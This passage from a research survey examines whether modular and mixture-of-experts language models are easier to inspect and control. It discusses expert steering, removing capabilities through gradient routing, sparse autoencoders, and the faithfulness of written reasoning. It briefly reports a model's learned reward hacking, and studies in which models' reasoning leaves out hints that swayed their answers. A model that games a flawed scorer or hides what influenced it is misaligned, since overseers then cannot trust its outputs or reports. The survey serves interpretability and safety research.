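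Wang and colleagues' experiment differs in several ways from the one in which routing statistics failed to predict the effects of ablation, so the two results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues blocked experts throughout an answer, often many at once, instead of removing one expert at one token. They chose experts by how much their use rose during a certain behaviour, not by how much the model used them in general. They also tested different sets of experts on separate problems first and kept the sets that worked best. Routing gave them good candidates, but they still needed experiments to find out what blocking those experts would do.

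Blocking experts did not always have the effect their labels suggested. On 100 mathematics problems, blocking the reflection experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers 5 per cent longer, even though the models wasted most of their tokens checking answers they already had. Blocking 200 planning experts made the answers 22 per cent shorter.

A newer Qwen model still produced plans without its planning experts, but the plans changed. Wang and colleagues found 314 points at which the model had already reached an answer and was about to begin another stage, and let it continue from each point with and without those experts. With them, its next plan was to wrap up in 23 cases and to try a new approach in another 23. Without them, the counts were 68 and 11. The remaining plans were neither. "Planning" is therefore a fair description of when these experts are active, but it doesn't describe well what the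 model loses without them.

The "execution" label fitted its experts better. Blocking a few of those experts made the model slower at simple arithmetic, and blocking more of them cut its accuracy to 40 per cent. But one language model produced all the labels, and Wang and colleagues did not check them against people's judgements.

### The same route to a right and a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks ReasonFormer about the fight song of the university in Lawrence, then about the fight song of a university in another town. Both questions take the HotpotQA route from the table, with the same weights. The model answers the first correctly. For the second, the passages mention both a fight song and a graduation hymn, and the model answers with the hymn. The routing records are identical, so an inspector could not use them to tell which answer was wrong.

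The record might still be true, because the model may have used its question-answering skill twice on each question and used it badly the second time. The labels in *Routes of Reasoning* have the same limitation, since they describe a sentence's role and not whether it is correct. If the model had added the current to the man's speed and got 14 km/h, that would still count as execution.

A mixture of experts produces a much longer record, which could differ between good and bad steps. *RouteVerify* (2026) reports such a difference in models that judge whether a step in a given solution is correct. Simple classifiers using the router scores ranked a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one 80 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and did better than a classifier that used only the text.

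The researchers then replaced a model's router scores with scores recorded from another solution. Replacing them at every layer changed the model's judgement more than random changes of the same size did. But scores from a wrong step generally had the same effect as scores from a correct one. Only one of the nine models leaned more towards "incorrect" when the replacement scores came from a wrong step. So the record contained information about whether a step was correct, but the models' judgements did not seem to depend much on that information. The prompt had also asked the models to look for errors. A model may not detect a mistake in its own reasoning, and its routing might then contain no sign of the mistake.

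Evidence also suggests that routing is least informative at the most difficult points. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares the experts that a router chose for a token with random alternatives that use the same amount of computation. The researchers measured how likely each choice made the next token in solutions known to be correct. The router usually chose well when the model was confident, but at the uncertain tokens on which hard problems depend, its choice did not indicate which experts would do best. Better combinations were available in the same model. The pattern held in four models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

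The researchers trace the problem to training, which scores only the route the model takes and never compares it with the alternatives. In two of the models, retraining only the last layer's router changed the success rate on competition mathematics. If a model goes wrong at one of these tokens, the record correctly shows which experts ran, but there may be no good reason why the router chose them over the others.

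## What can be controlled by acting on modules

Engineers may be able to control a model through its modules even if the routing record explains little. Wang and colleagues, for example, shortened a model's written reasoning by blocking certain experts.

### Four ways to act on a module

If a model has separate modules for skills such as logic, facts and code, an engineer can force a module on, switch it off, replace it, or remove it permanently.

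| Act | Example | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on | Give the logic module most of the weight on every question | Answers contain more inference | Reading and knowledge of facts |
| Switch off | Stop the router from choosing the facts module | Answers rely only on the text supplied | Reading and logic |
| Replace or retrain | Swap in a code module trained on newer programs | The model writes better code | All other skills, without retraining their modules |
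| Remove for good | Delete the code module before publishing the model | The model can't write code, even if someone tries to retrain it | All other skills |

The engineer should also be able to predict the effect from the module's name. If promoting a module called "nature" makes a model more likely to mention religion, the engineer has some influence over the model but can't use module names to plan changes to its behavior.

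A test of control has to measure the skills that should be preserved as well as the intended change. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for methods that steer ordinary models by adjusting their hidden states. With one method, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than with plain prompting at deciding whether to use a tool (42.0 against 40.5), but lower on the follow-up (16.3 against 24.5). Measuring only the first decision would have made the method look successful.

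### Forcing tokens onto a path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested what happens when a person overrides the router. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight experts per token in each layer. They built a path for religion by running words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and choosing, in each layer, the expert that most often had the highest weight.

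As the model generated text, the researchers added a fixed bonus, usually 8, to the router score of the path's expert in a band of middle layers. That expert joined the active set, and the router chose the other seven as usual. For comparison, they gave the same bonus to one random expert per layer.

Ye and colleagues had found that colons take different paths in Python code and in clock times. In code, a colon can introduce a variable's type, as in "total: int". In their first experiment, Athmaram and colleagues forced the colons in code onto the clock-time path, and the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 0.087 to 0.792. Forcing them onto a random path gave a share of 0.018. In one case, the model would normally have written "List[int] = [1, 2, 3", but on the clock-time path it wrote "188108824081".

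The change clearly affected the output, but 188108824081 is not a clock time. The path was taken from clock times but produced digits in general, so its name describes its source more accurately than its effect. The researchers checked that the output did not collapse into repetition, but they don't report whether the model could still do other work, such as finishing the program.

The religion path was built from Chinese words and its effect was measured on English ones, so that the model could not produce the effect just by repeating the words used to build the path. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the path made English religious words about seven times as probable as a random path did. For a second list of religious words, the increase was about twelvefold.

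The text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues give exact figures for this only in the case of a similar path for money. That path made money words 3.6 times as probable as the random path did, but they still made up only about 1 per cent of the text, no more than on the random path.

### Why the digits appeared and the religious words did not

Athmaram and colleagues think that once a model has written one digit, it is more likely to write another, whereas a single religious word may not lead to more. They tested the claim about digits by forcing the path for only part of a twelve-token continuation.

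| Tokens forced onto the clock-time path | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| The first | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

A push on the first four tokens gave most of the full effect, so digits already in the text do seem to make further digits more likely. The other half of the explanation, that religious words don't make further religious words more likely, is still a hypothesis.

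The religious words may also have been too rare to show up. Their combined probability rose from about 0.12 to 0.83 per cent per token. If the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the chance of at least one religious word in 20 tokens is about

1 − (1 − 0.0083)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

So even after a sevenfold increase, about 85 per cent of such passages would contain no religious word. In one test of the clock-time path, by contrast, the probability of tokens typical of clock times reached 0.457. The two experiments therefore differ both in the strength of the push and in whether the words reinforce themselves. A fairer comparison would use a format and a topic whose words are equally probable.

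### How much weight the forced expert gets

The bonus does more than add an expert to the active set. Because the weights come from a softmax, a bonus of 8 multiplies the expert's share relative to the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. If the expert would otherwise have had a share *w* among the active experts, its new weight is

new weight = *w*e⁸ / (*w*e⁸ + 1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.01, the forced expert's new weight is about 0.97. Athmaram and colleagues measured about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without being forced. Forcing one expert on at this strength therefore nearly switches off the other seven.

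Athmaram and colleagues set the religion expert's weight directly to measure its effect. At 0.42, religious words were 3.45 times as probable as in the untouched model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. A random expert did not raise the probability at any weight. They conclude that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and the weight determines its size. However, at the more natural weight of 0.42, the increase on the second word list was not statistically reliable, so most of the dependable control comes from weights the model would rarely use.

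Six of the nine topic paths (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time) did not reliably make words about their own topic more likely. The religion and money paths had strong effects, and the law path had a weak one. Promoting the nature path made words about nature less likely and religious words more likely. Promoting the law path increased the likelihood of religious words about as much as that of legal ones. The religion path had a threefold effect in Qwen1.5-MoE but none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

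An expert's label predicts its effect better when the expert is very simple. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* uses small models, with about 80 million parameters, in which each expert detects one pattern in the hidden state and adds another. The researchers could see which words an expert's output favours and label the expert before intervening. Steering the router towards an expert labelled for time words made such words more likely on 98 per cent of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 per cent. But only about 15 per cent of the experts had one clear meaning, and the researchers again measured probabilities, not whole answers.

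Two controls can also interfere with each other. In the same study, steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent on one set of prompts. Also steering towards a place expert in the same layer cut that increase to 41 per cent. When the second expert was instead a number expert in a different layer, the increase was 513 per cent.

### Steering MiCRo

AlKhamissi and colleagues come closest to the kind of control a user might want. They steer MiCRo by leaving one expert active along with the language expert, which the model needs for nearly everything. With the social expert switched off, the model gives an answer that they describe as logically coherent but lacking in empathy. The effect is visible in whole answers and matches the name of the missing expert.

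The evidence consists of examples in four figures, three from the three-billion-parameter model and one from the smaller model. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how often the steering works or how accurate the steered answers are. MiCRo does much worse at mathematics without its logic expert, so a setting that makes its replies to someone in debt more empathetic might also make it worse at adding up what they owe. Researchers could test this by collecting answers to a few hundred prompts, asking people to rate the answers for empathy without knowing which experts were active, and checking the facts and sums separately.

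Zhong and colleagues report no test in which a person overrides ReasonFormer's router. This test would be easy to run because the model has only six modules and three steps. For the question about where to find magazines, the router gave the facts module a weight of 0.97 at the second step. A researcher could give that weight to the logic module instead and check whether the answer was still "bookstore". Repeating this over a dataset would show whether people can steer the model by choosing its route.

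### Leaving out an expert

A more practical use of modules is to control which data a model draws on. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their texts, and to be able to withdraw later.

They first trained an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. For each private collection, they built a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers. They froze one expert and the shared attention layers, and trained the other expert on 50 billion tokens of the private data. Each new expert therefore learned to work with the same public expert, and through it with the other new experts.

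Each expert also has its own list of numbers, which the router compares with a token's hidden state to calculate that expert's score. Combining the experts means putting these lists together, and leaving one out means deleting its list and its weights. The private text changed only that list and those weights during the expert's training, so deleting them removes what the model learned from the text at that stage.

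Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. When they left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. They show this result in a graph without exact figures, but other scores indicate how much such a removal could lower performance.

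| Test | Public model alone | Public model trained further on matching data | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

The public model scores 76.0 on news writing even though Shi and colleagues excluded news articles from its training text. Removing the news expert can satisfy a newspaper that wants its articles out of the model, but it won't stop the model from writing news. FlexOlmo's design guarantees control over the model's data but not over its skills.

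### Replacing an expert

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, built a similar model with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, plus one that preserves the original model. To upgrade a skill, they trained a new expert, replaced the old one with it, and retrained only the router. Upgrading the code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points, and upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0. Scores in the other areas stayed about the same. This is good evidence that engineers can improve one module at a time.

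An expert's name is a less reliable guide to what changes when the expert is first added to the model. Adding the mathematics expert to the original model raised the mathematics score from 23.6 to 57.9, as expected from its name, but it also raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5 and lowered the chat score from 48.9 to 43.4. With all four new experts, the chat score was 38.7. Morrison and colleagues had mixed general instruction examples into each expert's training data, which may explain some of these side effects.

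They also had to give up some of FlexOlmo's separation. When they kept the shared layers frozen throughout, the experts learned much less from the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. So they let each expert's training change some of the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions when they combined the experts. Deleting the code expert from such a model would leave its contribution to the averaged layers in place.

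Engineers can also edit a module directly. In small models, *Geometric Routing* overwrote the output of an expert associated with places, and the probability of place names fell by 46 per cent on relevant prompts but did not change on control prompts. This worked because each expert's output is a single list of numbers. ReasonFormer's logic module has three full transformer layers, so it has no such obvious place to edit.

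### Confining a capability so that it can be removed

Permanent removal is hardest if a skill has already spread through the model, so some researchers control where the model learns it in the first place. During training, a model calculates a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce its error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes depending on the text. In simplified form,

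new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

For text about viruses, the mask might be 1 in a small region set aside for virology and 0 elsewhere. The whole model still processes the text, but only that region learns from it. After training, the engineer deletes the region.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "virus", and directed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first harmed the model's predictions on general text as much as on virology text. The loss rose by 1.69 nats on virology and 1.94 on general text, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value on both.

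A short period of training on general text repaired most of this. The researchers then tried to restore the model's knowledge of virology by training it on two documents about the subject. Afterwards, the loss on virology text was still 0.182 nats higher than before the deletion, but the loss on general text was only 0.032 nats higher. These increases mean the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 17 per cent on virology and 3 per cent on general text. The removal was selective in the end, but the model could still predict most virology text fairly well.

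Later versions remove more of the targeted knowledge and do less damage to the rest of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and confined knowledge of biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They switched these parts off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. This method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

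To test how well the removal lasted, researchers retrained the finished model on biology and counted the steps until it caught up with an ordinary model. It needed 350 steps, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects such as medicine. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a standard method for making a finished model forget, needed only 50.

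*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. The 800-million-parameter version has a large core that always runs and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It has no learned router, so a person decides which modules run. A company could give a vaccine laboratory the virology module and withhold it from the public.

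The measure of remaining knowledge is how far through its training an ordinary model would be when it predicted the text equally well. A score of 1 means the modular model matches the fully trained ordinary one. In a trial with children's stories, topics whose modules stayed on averaged 0.95, while one topic scored 0.61 after its module was removed. A model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, because predicting any story depends mostly on general English, so the 0.61 is not evidence that much knowledge of the topic remained. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size.

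In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to confine a model's tendency to exploit a flawed scoring system to an add-on. Removing the add-on almost eliminated the behavior.

### When other parts supply the skill

A model may have several ways of producing the same answer, so removing a module may not remove every answer the module can produce. Suppose a facts module can answer 80 of 100 questions, the rest of the model can answer 70 without it, and 60 questions are in both groups. The whole model can then answer 80 + 70 − 60 = 90 questions. Removing the module lowers the score to 70, a drop of only 20, even though the module can answer 80. For someone who needs the model not to know these facts, the 70 questions it can still answer matter more than the size of the drop.

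When Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model further on mathematics alone, its code score rose from 1.1 to 15.8, close to the full model's 17.2. An engineer who left out the code expert might therefore find that the model could still write much of the same code using its mathematics expert.

Redundancy makes switching a module off less effective, but it does not prevent an engineer from forcing one on. Athmaram and colleagues found both results with the religion path. They removed one of its experts, at one layer, on prompts for which the router had chosen it. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a similar expert from outside the path, but the margin of error included zero. The model may have compensated for the missing expert, as OLMoE seemed to do when it lost most of its active experts in an early layer. So an expert can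 push a model towards a topic without being necessary for it.

Gradient routing reduces redundancy by preventing the rest of the model from learning the skill. It can do this even with unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned to predict virology text, it also helps predict unlabelled virology text, which leaves fewer errors for the rest of the model to learn from. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 when they filtered out the labelled examples and trained an ordinary model on the rest.

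Some knowledge still leaks into the other parts. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish confined to a removable region. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

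Other skills are harder to separate because they include useful knowledge. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon, for example, is ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues warn that when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They even let the core learn from virology text half of the time, because the module learns the subject less well if the core learns none of it. They have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

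A user can also restore a removed skill through the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to users who supply the missing information in the prompt, as models trained on filtered data are. For example, a model without a virology module may still be able to reason about a virology paper included in the prompt.

Reasoning skills like ReasonFormer's are harder to remove than subjects. People can label a document as virology or Spanish, but almost any document requires some inference, so there is no obvious set of documents to withhold from the rest of the model. ReasonFormer's logic examples also trained its representation module, general module and decoder, so deleting the logic module would leave in place whatever those parts had learned about logic.

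## Easier than what: ordinary models, written reasoning and the price of modules

A skill module that engineers can't remove cleanly may still let them inspect and control a model better than any other method they have. The main alternatives are analysing an ordinary model after training and reading the reasoning that a model writes out.

### Finding features in a finished model

The usual tool for analysing a finished model is the sparse autoencoder, which Lasy and colleagues used to describe experts. This small extra network rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a long list:

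hidden state ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Each item, or feature, has a fixed pattern of numbers dᵢ and a strength zᵢ, which is zero for most features at any moment. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original hidden state. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a list of 65,536 features, of which about 128 were active at once. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for.

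Those guesses can be as unreliable as module names. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from general web text. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. These figures include weak activations. In the combination with the lowest figure, only 23 of the 100 features activated strongly.

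The researchers then asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. It had up to ten rounds to write non-reasoning text that activated a feature, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Some responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down".

This is a demanding test, and a feature could fail it and still be useful. Ma and colleagues also point out that they tested features one at a time, while information about reasoning may be spread over many. ReasonFormer's modules might do no better, because its logic module learned from statements that followed expressions such as "therefore", and the router may have learned to detect the expression rather than the inference. A researcher could easily check this by inserting "therefore" into a shopping list and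 seeing whether the logic module's weight rises.

Autoencoders are also improving. *Beyond Token Scale* trained one on the average hidden state of a whole passage instead of on single tokens, then tested it on passages in which someone abandons one plan for another, with cue words such as "wait" removed. It detected 66 per cent of these passages, compared with under 5 per cent for two autoencoders trained on single tokens. Its features are less detailed, however, because each describes a passage rather than a particular word. The language model was also reading text supplied by the researchers, so the result doesn't establish that the same feature is active when the model changes its own plan.

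Locating the relevant part of an ordinary model does not guarantee control over it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's hidden states contained nearly perfect information about hazards that its answers often missed. Adjusting the hidden states corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of 65 correct detections. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines a much narrower mistake, a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. In all five model families tested, the last quarter of the network determined the sign. Interventions there corrected from 4 to 93 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task, and the model whose errors were best located was the hardest to correct.

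A written instruction may work better than either kind of intervention. In Cai and colleagues' tests, three models followed instructions and completed the follow-up to a decision about using a tool better with prompting than with any steering method. Choosing which experts run can make MiCRo's replies more empathetic, but the examples compare the experts only with one another. Showing that the experts make control easier would also require comparing them with a prompt that asks for empathy.

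### Reading what the model writes

Written reasoning can be read without special tools, and it can include intermediate results. For the question about the animal in the Congolese reserve, a model might write that the animal is the bonobo and then give its former name. ReasonFormer's routing record could list the question-answering module twice, but it would not contain the word "bonobo".

A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 open models. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. For one OLMo model, one method gave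 81.0 per cent and another gave 71.9.

People who see only the final answer are likely to miss more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' thinking text with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong option suggested by a hint. The two diverged in 55.4 per cent of them. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning acknowledged hints most often in the first study, the figure was 92.5 per cent, so its visible answers presumably left out most of the hints. Some models may have chosen the wrong option without using the hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge.

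Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured completeness without relying only on hints. They had a capable language model mark which earlier steps each step of a solution logically needs. They then measured how much those needed steps help the original model predict the next one, compared with the question alone (D₂), and how much the rest of its earlier text helps beyond that (D₁). The share of the model's dependence that the marked steps do not explain is

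D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.1 from the question alone, 0.6 with the needed steps, and 0.8 with everything it has written. Then D₂ is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79, and D₁ is ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. The unexplained share is 0.29/2.08, or 14 per cent. (The study compares whole probability distributions rather than single probabilities, but the principle is the same.)

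For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the unexplained share was about 18 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, 20 per cent on a harder set and 26 per cent on multi-hop questions. For the final answers alone, it was 3 to 5 per cent. Some of the unexplained dependence may be harmless. For example, earlier steps that call a speed *v* make a later *v* easier to predict, even when the later step doesn't logically need them.

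The measure can also miss hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues gave the model an outline of the solution and told it not to mention the outline, the share rose from 26 to 33 per cent on the multi-hop questions, but only from 17.7 to 18.9 per cent on the first set of mathematics problems. The measure also leaves out reasoning that the model doesn't write down. If a model works out the answer from the question and then writes a justification, the answer may depend very little on any written step. Boppana and colleagues' classifiers could often predict a model's answer well before it appeared in the written reasoning.

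Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record, but ReasonFormer's routing record leaves out far more, including every fact and intermediate result. Some models provide both records. MiCRo writes out its reasoning as well as routing between modules, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also writes out its reasoning, is a mixture of experts. The value of their routing records depends on what they add for someone who can already read the text. In *Routes of Reasoning*, classifiers using router scores identified the kind of step better than ones using word frequencies, but a person reading the text would probably also beat word frequencies, so the result doesn't show that router scores would help that person.

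### The three records compared

| | Skill modules | Sparse autoencoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can see | The modules that ran and their weights | Active features, with guessed descriptions | Statements, including intermediate results |
| Level of detail | A whole question in ReasonFormer; a token at each layer in MiCRo | A token or passage at one layer | A sentence or step |
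| What is certain | The listed modules ran | The features add up roughly to the hidden state | The model wrote this text before its answer |
| What still needs a test | Whether the modules did what their names say | Whether the descriptions are right and the model uses the features | Whether the answer depended on the text and whether anything is missing |

The guarantees cover only the mechanism and don't ensure that a person will correctly understand why the model gave its answer. The best comparison would therefore measure how well people do this with each record. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people or tools predict errors or find faults in matched modular and ordinary models.

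The closest comparison is by Herbst and colleagues, who tested whether single neurons have clearer meanings in mixtures of experts than in dense models. They trained small classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, from between 1 and 64 neurons. Across 12 models, the classifiers did better with neurons from the mixtures, especially when they could use only one neuron. They also did better with OLMoE than with a dense OLMo model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar difference in very small networks.

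However, the design of the larger comparison favours mixtures. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer, and in the mixtures also from any expert, so the mixtures had many more chances to contain a suitable neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it. Even if expert neurons are cleaner, a person may not be able to use them to find a reasoning error. Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, suggest checking a mathematics answer more closely if it strongly activates experts for creative writing, but they leave this idea to future work.

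AlKhamissi and colleagues already have suitable models for a direct test: MiCRo, their version without assigned skills, and an ordinary dense model trained from the same starting point on a matching amount of data. Experimenters could show people solutions from all three, include the routing record with some of them, and count how often people identify the wrong answers. They could also damage one part of each model and measure how long an engineer takes to find the damage. Engineers working on the dense model should be able to use an autoencoder, since the comparison is with the best alternative.

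### The cost in accuracy

If modules make a model less accurate, some users will reject them even if they are clear. EMO's scores are close to the matching standard mixture of experts' scores, but usually slightly lower. The table also includes shorter training runs on 130 billion tokens, with a dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token.

| Test | Standard, full run | EMO, full run | Standard, short run | EMO, short run | Dense, short run |
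|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| Five generative tasks | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 33.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The 1.9-point gap on GSM8K is about 25 of the test's 1,319 problems. On a test of this size, the gap has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points, so it could be chance if taken alone. But the standard model leads on the same four rows in both the full and the short runs, which suggests that modules do lower scores slightly. In the full runs, the loss is largest on tasks where the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one.

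Both mixtures score well above the dense model. Replacing a small dense model with EMO would improve accuracy and add modularity, but it would require memory for 14 billion parameters instead of about one billion.

Whether MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable baselines, as AlKhamissi and colleagues write, depends on the baseline. At each of the two Llama sizes, MiCRo beats the modular model without assigned skills on six of eight tests, but the dense model beats MiCRo on seven. The average scores across the eight tests follow.

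| Starting model | Dense | Modules without assigned skills | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

Dividing the model into modules lowers scores by 2.7 points at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger one, and giving the modules distinct skills recovers about half of that loss. Most gaps between MiCRo and the dense model are small, but at the smaller size MiCRo scores 59.6 on one set of easy science questions, while the dense model scores 64.3. MiCRo must also store four copies of every layer.

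More training can remove the loss in test scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the smaller Llama versions further on examples of preferred and rejected answers. MiCRo then averaged 26.8 over four of the tests, compared with 25.4 for the dense model. The OLMo version also outscored its dense counterpart, by 31.0 to 30.1. A designer could reasonably accept a loss of about a point, but only if the modules do what their names say.

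### Durability and scale

Developers keep training a model after its first version, so a division between modules is useful only if it lasts. MiCRo's last training stage, on 939,000 general examples, did nothing to preserve its division, but the router in the smaller Llama version continued to send each kind of question to much the same experts. The experts could still have changed how they process the tokens they receive. The ablations are better evidence on that point, because the finished model still did much worse at mathematics without its logic expert.

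The result depends on giving every expert its own attention part, which adds many parameters. With shared attention, the experts in the larger Llama version did not specialise. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because two small SmolLM2 models with shared attention, with 135 and 360 million parameters, specialised only partly and often fell back on the language expert.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also replaced the general examples with medical ones, and MiCRo remained about as accurate as the dense model. For this experiment and the one on preferred answers, they report accuracy but not whether the experts kept their roles. Nobody has published a comparison of ReasonFormer's modules before and after fine-tuning. Analysis after training partly avoids this problem, because researchers can build a new autoencoder for each new version of a model. But they have to repeat the work for each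 version and for every layer they want to study. The autoencoders in *Beyond Token Scale* needed a billion tokens of text for a single layer.

Models with named reasoning skills have also been small. ReasonFormer uses 294 to 407 million parameters per question, and MiCRo starts from models with at most 3 billion. EMO has 14 billion in total, but its experts have no named skills. Wang and colleagues note that mixtures of experts now reach trillions of parameters. Larger models might be easier or harder to divide. The widening gap between kept and removed subjects in Roland and colleagues' access-control models suggests easier, while MiCRo's shared-attention variant suggests harder. Researchers have tested written reasoning on much larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters, and users can read it without retraining anything.

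### Building modules in or finding them afterwards

The best argument for building modules in is that researchers know the boundaries before the model answers any questions. An engineer can write down what the facts module should do, test those weights, and repeat the test on the next version. Features found after training have less stable boundaries. In *Beyond Token Scale*, five kinds of autoencoder trained on the same layer and text produced different features. In a random sample of features from one kind, 34.8 per cent represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 per cent for a standard autoencoder. If a researcher finds no feature for some kind of reasoning, the autoencoder may simply have missed it.

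Knowing which part of a model holds a capability matters most to someone who wants to remove it. With gradient routing, engineers choose that part before training, whereas in an ordinary model they have to search for the knowledge afterwards and may miss some of it.

One advantage of analysing a model after training is that nobody has to choose the right list of skills beforehand. ReasonFormer's list omits arithmetic and separates logic from natural language inference, although the two overlap. Wang and colleagues avoided predefined subjects in EMO for similar reasons: labels for the training text can be ambiguous and hard to obtain, they introduce human biases, and a fixed list makes it harder to apply the model to new subjects.

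An ordinary model may also organise its work in ways that no designer would choose. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features important for reasoning badly damaged a model's ability to produce formal mathematical notation. The researchers conclude that reasoning and formatting do not have independent modules. A designer might well have separated the two, and training would then have had to work against or around that division. Han and colleagues, however, found a broad separation between language and formal reasoning in six models that nobody had designed to have one. Both studies examined what models had learned, and researchers can apply the same methods to any model whose weights they can get, including those people already use.

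Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. EMO fixes the rule by which experts form groups, but the subject of each group emerges from training. Similarly, *CORTEX* (2026) divides a dense model's weights into groups and uses training signals from different subjects to learn which groups to share and which to specialise. It then measures how well the resulting modules match the subjects. The method improved the model's predictions on mixtures of subjects without changing its architecture. But both EMO and CORTEX divide the model by field of knowledge rather than by kind of reasoning.
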